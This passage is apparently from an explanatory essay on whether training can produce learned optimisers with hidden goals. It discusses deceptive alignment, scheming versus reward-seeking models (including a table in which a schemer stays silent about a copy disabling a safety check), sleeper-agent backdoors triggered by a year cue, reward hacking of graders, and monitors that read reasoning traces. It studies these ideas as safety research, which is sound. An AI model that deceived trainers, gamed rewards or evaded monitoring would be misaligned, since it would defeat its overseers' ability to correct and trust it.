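Training could also produce a network that runs on habits, with no search at all. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes more attractive as tasks become more varied, and illustrate this with a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has $P$ bits to spend across $N$ kinds of task that each need a different strategy. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a search that contributes $x$ bits to every task, and divide the rest among task-specific habits. The best amount of search is

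$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. With 10 kinds of task, the best $x$ is 5, so search contributes 5 bits to each task and habits contribute 97.5. With 40 kinds, the best $x$ is 20, and search contributes 20 bits while habits contribute only 15.

A preference for simple networks also favours search, because a short procedure for solving any maze takes less space than a list of turns for each one. Memory helps too, because a search has to store intermediate results. A network that predicts people may need machinery for reasoning about their goals, which it could also use to pursue goals of its own. But limits on computing time work against search, because ready-made rules are faster. And because gradient descent changes a network gradually, it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

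A reasoning model meets several of the conditions that favour a learned optimiser. It trains on very varied tasks, it is first trained on human writing, and it can store intermediate results in its reasoning trace. Hubinger and colleagues were confident in 2019 that no existing system contained a dangerous learned optimiser, but those systems had much less of all three.

### Deceptive alignment

A learned optimiser with the wrong objective might still score perfectly in training if it understood what training was for. In the paper's example, a robot lives through five episodes on a small grid. The reward is for reaching corner A, but the robot's internal objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training covers the first two episodes and will change the robot's objective to A if it goes to B in either of them. If the robot goes straight to B, it gets there once. If it goes to A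 twice and then to B, it gets there three times. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and give three conditions for it:

1. The model's internal objective extends across parameter updates, beyond the task at hand.
2. The model can tell that training selects for some base objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

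Today's language models plausibly meet the second and third conditions. Their pretraining text describes how developers train and release models, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned at length about how to satisfy an automated scorer. The first condition is the hardest to meet. RL on language models usually scores each episode separately, so it doesn't directly reward a model for caring about what happens afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues think a longer-range objective is most plausible if the training tasks require planning across episodes. The LessWrong post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* separates models that seek reward on the current episode from those that seek it for a larger "self", such as every model with the same weights. It notes that these motivations are very similar, so a small change might turn one into the other.

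Once a deceptive model behaves perfectly in training, its score no longer depends on its real objective, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change. The objective could then persist through any amount of further training on the same kinds of task. But training might also correct the objective before the model understands enough to deceive, or produce a model whose objective is to do whatever the reward specifies. Deception also puts the model at a disadvantage, because it has to use some of its computation to look for chances to defect. On a hard task, that disadvantage might be too small to matter.

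### What each stage selects for

Next-token training selects for accurate predictions of text that people wrote. The model's outputs don't affect the text it is trained on next, so training doesn't select for influencing the future. The model predicts better if it can continue the writing of an honest programmer, a fraudster or a chess player, each with different goals, but favouring one of these goals across all documents doesn't improve its predictions. The training data don't determine how the model will behave in situations that nobody has written about, such as controlling a company's servers as an AI agent.

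Outcome rewards select for whole responses that end well, so a token early in a long trace gets credit for a success thousands of tokens later. RL can therefore reward planning over that distance. Models that write the same responses get the same reward, whether they aim to solve the problem, aim to satisfy the grader, or have learned a set of useful habits. Consequences after the end of a rollout don't affect its reward, so RL neither strengthens nor removes an objective for being about those consequences.

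A student trained on filtered traces is learning to predict text it didn't write, as in pretraining. The filter keeps any trace that passes its check, so it can't distinguish a teacher whose objective was correct answers from one whose objective was high scores. It is also unclear why the student produces such text, because many different computations could predict the same traces.

On-policy distillation, like reinforcement learning, trains the student on text it writes itself, but Thinking Machines' version rewards each token only for how well that token matches the teacher's probabilities. If the student started a plan of its own that helped 500 tokens later, the tokens that started the plan would get no reward for that later benefit. The student can still learn to plan if the teacher's probabilities reflect a plan. Training addresses the student's mistakes only on the chosen prompts,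 so its behavior on prompts unlike them remains uncertain.

### What reward does to a model

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents mostly won't have reward as their goal, although RL textbooks often describe an agent as trying to maximise it. In the kind of RL he considers, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot's network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens computations about those. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself. But none of its existing aims would lead it to do so, and pressing the button could make it care about buttons instead of rubbish.

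Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with high reward, such as tidy rooms. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it produced people who want friends and food and seldom care about the frequency of their genes. Mathematical proofs that RL finds the reward-maximising policy don't support the objection either, because they assume that the agent explores every option. An agent in the real world won't do that, since some options would destroy it.

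This argument works well against the claim that reward-seeking follows from the definition of RL, but less well against Hubinger and colleagues, who also expect a learned objective to differ from the reward. Turner's robot does acquire goals, and if every bin in training were red, it might learn to value putting things in red containers.

Turner's main claim is still disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, and calls for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. GRPO, the algorithm behind most open reasoning models, belongs to the same family, so the essay applies to it.

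However, Turner explicitly left out what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model, and this could change the conclusion. He writes that an agent most easily comes to care about reward if it already makes some decisions because of reward. A base model has read about exams, graders and RL, and reasoning models often write about the tests they have to pass. When such thoughts come before a reward, the update strengthens them along with everything else in the rollout. Turner's mechanism therefore predicts some reward-seeking in these models, although he expected it to be a secondary motive.

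### Predictors that fine-tuning conditions

Another account holds that a base model is a predictor without goals, and that fine-tuning only changes what it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) examines the risks of using models as predictors. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives this account some support, because it works like Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{R/b}$ as the strength of the evidence. An assistant would then be the base model's prediction of how a text continues, given that the text scores well. Any goal the assistant seems to have would belong to the character whose words the model predicts.

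This account fits emergent misalignment well, including the prompts that switch it on and off. But using a prediction of what a dangerous writer would write can still be dangerous. The paper points out that asking a predictor for more means conditioning on something less likely, which increases the risk.

Suppose a predictor believes that a malign AI wrote one in 1,000 documents of some kind, and that people wrote the rest. A developer asks for a proof so good that people manage it once in 10,000 documents, while the AI always does. The probability that the AI wrote such a proof is

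$$\frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.91$$

The predictor would then mostly continue the document as it expects a malign AI to write it.

The account is limited because the Bayesian formula describes an optimum that real training runs such as R1-Zero's don't reach. A long RL run may also teach computations that never helped to predict text, and a model that predicts well might not be only a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* itself lists as a risk the possibility that the model is really a deceptive agent.

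### Three motivations with the same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which treats a motivation as a pattern in the network that competes for influence. A pattern gains influence if it causes actions that lead training to strengthen it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three kinds of pattern that gain influence this way. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. Schemers want influence to pursue some other long-term goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims and habits that together produce the behaviour training selects for.

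Suppose three models are trained on programming problems like the one about music students. The first model's objective is a high reward on the current task. The second's is to gain more computing power for copies of itself in the long run, and it pursues high reward because its developers would retrain or discard a model that scored poorly. The third has learned to solve easy problems directly and to return stored answers when a problem is hard and its tests are visible. All three solve the easy problems, return stored answers for the hard ones, and earn a reward of 1 every time. If a GRPO group contained one rollout from each, all three advantages would be zero, so the reward could not favour one motivation over another.

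After training, they would probably behave differently:

| Situation | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Bundle of habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers offer it control of its own reward in a sealed environment, and it believes them | Sets the reward to the maximum | Refuses, to avoid losing its chance of deployment | Carries on with the task |
| It monitors a copy of itself that is disabling a safety check | Reports the copy, if it expects a reward for that | Stays silent, if it thinks it can do so safely | Does whatever earned reward in similar tasks |
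| It helps to train its successor with little supervision | Does what it expects will score well now | Tries to give the successor its own goal | Follows its usual habits |

The first two rows draw on Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which argues that reward-seekers are easier to notice than schemers. A model that cares only about the current reward has no reason to wait for a better chance. But it may not believe the offer in the first row, and training against this test could teach it to distrust such offers. Removing every visible reward-seeker could also leave the developer with a model that gives up reward now to keep its influence later.

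All three earn the same reward, so something else must determine which one training produces. Training might favor a single goal that applies everywhere, because every task strengthens it. Redwood Research suggests that scheming has a disadvantage, because a schemer needs extra reasoning about when to stop cooperating, and that reasoning might disappear if it never affects the schemer's actions in training. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about simplicity partly favors the schemer, since a deceptive model can work out from its input what its developers want and needn't store all of it. The case for a single goal also depends on how much it would replace. A model that knows it should score well must still be able to prove a theorem or repair a program, so it would need most of the habits anyway.

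The exact form of the reward also matters. RL theory defines the return of an action as the sum of the later rewards, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With one reward at the end of a response and no discounting, every token has the same return. A model that seeks reward for the whole response then behaves like one that chooses each action only for that action's return. Rewarding individual tokens would make the two behave differently. Redwood Research thinks the second kind of model might be safer, because no single action could achieve a takeover, so a takeover would require collusion between separate actions.

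These are idealised types, and Redwood Research expects real models to be mixtures of them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them, and that such reflection could turn out to be the main source of an AI's motivations.

### Optimisation learned from prediction alone

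Some premises of these arguments are now open to experiment. One is that ordinary training can install an optimisation procedure that nobody programmed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) found signs of this in small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained explicitly on regression problems. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, then trained transformers only to predict the next element of synthetic sequences. They proposed that the network builds a small model Φ of each sequence as it reads, by lowering the error

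$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

where $s_{t'}$ is the element at position $t'$. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the best Φ is 2, because each number is twice the one before. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives Φ = 1 and predicts that 4 comes next. A second step gives 1.5 and predicts 6, and a third gives 1.75 and predicts 7, on the way to the right answer, 8.

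A trained network with a single simplified layer carried out one such step almost exactly. The predictions of standard seven-layer transformers closely matched those of seven steps of a related, faster method. The parameters stay fixed, and the optimisation takes place in the activations.

It is unresolved whether large language models do the same. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) tested LLaMA-7B, which was pretrained on natural text. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but the model's answers depended on the order of the examples in its prompt. The paper also noted that one theoretical construction requires some parameter matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's have far fewer zeros. This evidence counts against plain gradient descent, but a language model might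 still use some other optimisation procedure.

Even in the synthetic case, the optimiser's objective is only to predict the current sequence, which agrees with the training loss, and the optimiser starts afresh with each sequence. This case shows that training can produce a learned optimiser, but it gives little evidence about whether training would produce one with a lasting goal.

### Planning inside networks

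Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a search much closer to the kind that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. It learned by RL and had no built-in model of the game. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from its activations which way it would later push a box off each square. Over the whole board, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, worked on several at once, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked.

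When the researchers edited these internal plans, the agent carried out the edited versions, so the plans influenced its actions. Its ability to benefit from extra computation emerged alongside the plans during training. The network can run several rounds of computation before each move, which fits the prediction that memory favours search. But the reward also measures getting boxes onto targets, so the agent's planning doesn't show whether it would pursue that goal or the reward if the two diverged.

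Planning inside language models seems more modest. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Of the five Qwen3 models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. When they switched off the features that represent "accountant" and similar words, the models chose "an" less often. Strengthening those features in cases where the models had failed improved performance.

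Rhyming couplets require planning over a whole line. Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared the word "rabbit" and wrote a line that led up to it. The larger models in Hanna and Ameisen's study found a rhyme more than half the time, but seldom shaped the line towards it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information there. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These papers used different models and tests, so it isn't yet clear how common such planning is. In all of them, the goal is a word or rhyme that the prompt calls for.

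### Search in the trace

Reasoning models can also search within their written reasoning. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) connects long reasoning traces to meta-RL, in which a policy makes several practice attempts at a new task and is scored on how well it does afterwards. A reasoning model can make all its practice attempts within one trace. A program gives the whole output a reward of 0 or 1, so the policy is free to decide how many attempts to make and how to check them.

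If a model tries 556 for the school problem, checks and rejects it, and goes on to 1,251, it is searching through candidates using its own test. On this reading, GRPO is the base optimiser and the reasoning model is a learned optimiser. The dispute over sharpening is partly about whether RL created this search or made an existing behaviour more common, but the trained model can optimise in either case.

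Being able to optimise is different from having a stable goal. In the school problem, the question supplies the objective, and if the next user asks for a limerick, the same model will search for rhymes. Deceptive alignment requires a goal that stays the same across tasks and persists through parameter updates. OpenAI found only weak correlations between its models' behaviour on different alignment tests, which gives little sign of a single goal behind everything they do. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that current AIs tend to accumulate errors and become incoherent over very long contexts, which would make it hard for them to pursue a long-term plan consistently.

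It also matters where the search takes place, because a deceptive model would have to do its strategic reasoning either in writing or inside the network. A written search leaves a record that a monitor can read, even if the record is incomplete. A search inside the network has to fit into the computation available for each token, and in the open models it so far appears to reach only a word or a line ahead. GPT-6 Astra's much longer time horizon on mathematics without a written reasoning trace suggests that the amount of reasoning models can do inside the network is growing.

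### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave on a cue, then tested whether safety training would remove the behaviour once learned. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, RL and training on prompts designed to provoke it. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. It persisted even when the researchers distilled that reasoning away, so that the model acted on the cue without writing out why.

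This supports one step in the argument, that training may fail to remove a behaviour that doesn't appear while training is under way. It isn't evidence that ordinary training would create the behaviour, because the researchers put it there. A conditional behaviour can also persist without any goal behind it. The model only has to detect "2024", and safety training on other prompts does little to remove the response.

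How well safety training works also depends on the cue. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations was effective against this subtle cue but worked poorly against simple ones, as in the Anthropic study. The difference between the two kinds of cue was smaller for the larger model they tested. A model that had to infer that training was over would rely on a cue more like the headlines than a fixed phrase.

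### What distillation copies

Even if a teacher has its own objective, its student may learn a different one. Off-policy distillation trains the student only on text the teacher wrote, and many different objectives could produce the same text. In the maze example, a teacher that seeks doors always walks to a red door in its demonstrations. A student trained on them might learn to seek doors, to seek red things, or to follow familiar turns. Distillation therefore leaves the objective undetermined a second time, and a student could acquire a bad objective from a teacher with a good one, or a good objective from a teacher with a bad one.

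What the student learns should depend on its size and the variety of the data. If the demonstrations cover enough different mazes, learning the teacher's search may be the shortest way to predict them all. A small student may lack the capacity for this and learn rougher habits instead. When the search is written out in the trace, the student can copy it directly, along with any goal the teacher states there. The student models trained by Li and colleagues did learn to try, check and revert from traces like these.

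A schemer's objective would be harder to pass on through distillation. Its responses in training look like those of other models, so a dataset of its filtered solutions might contain no examples of the behaviour that distinguishes it. The student would learn to solve problems but might not learn the plan to defect later. The sleeper agents are only a partial counterexample, because the distillation data in that study included both the bad behaviour and the cue that triggers it.

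On-policy distillation compares the student with the teacher in more situations, including ones that only the student would get into, but even a perfect match in those doesn't establish whether the two models would match in others. When both models start from the same parameters, the student might also acquire an objective from the teacher through subliminal learning, although the traits passed on in subliminal learning experiments were much simpler than a plan to deceive.
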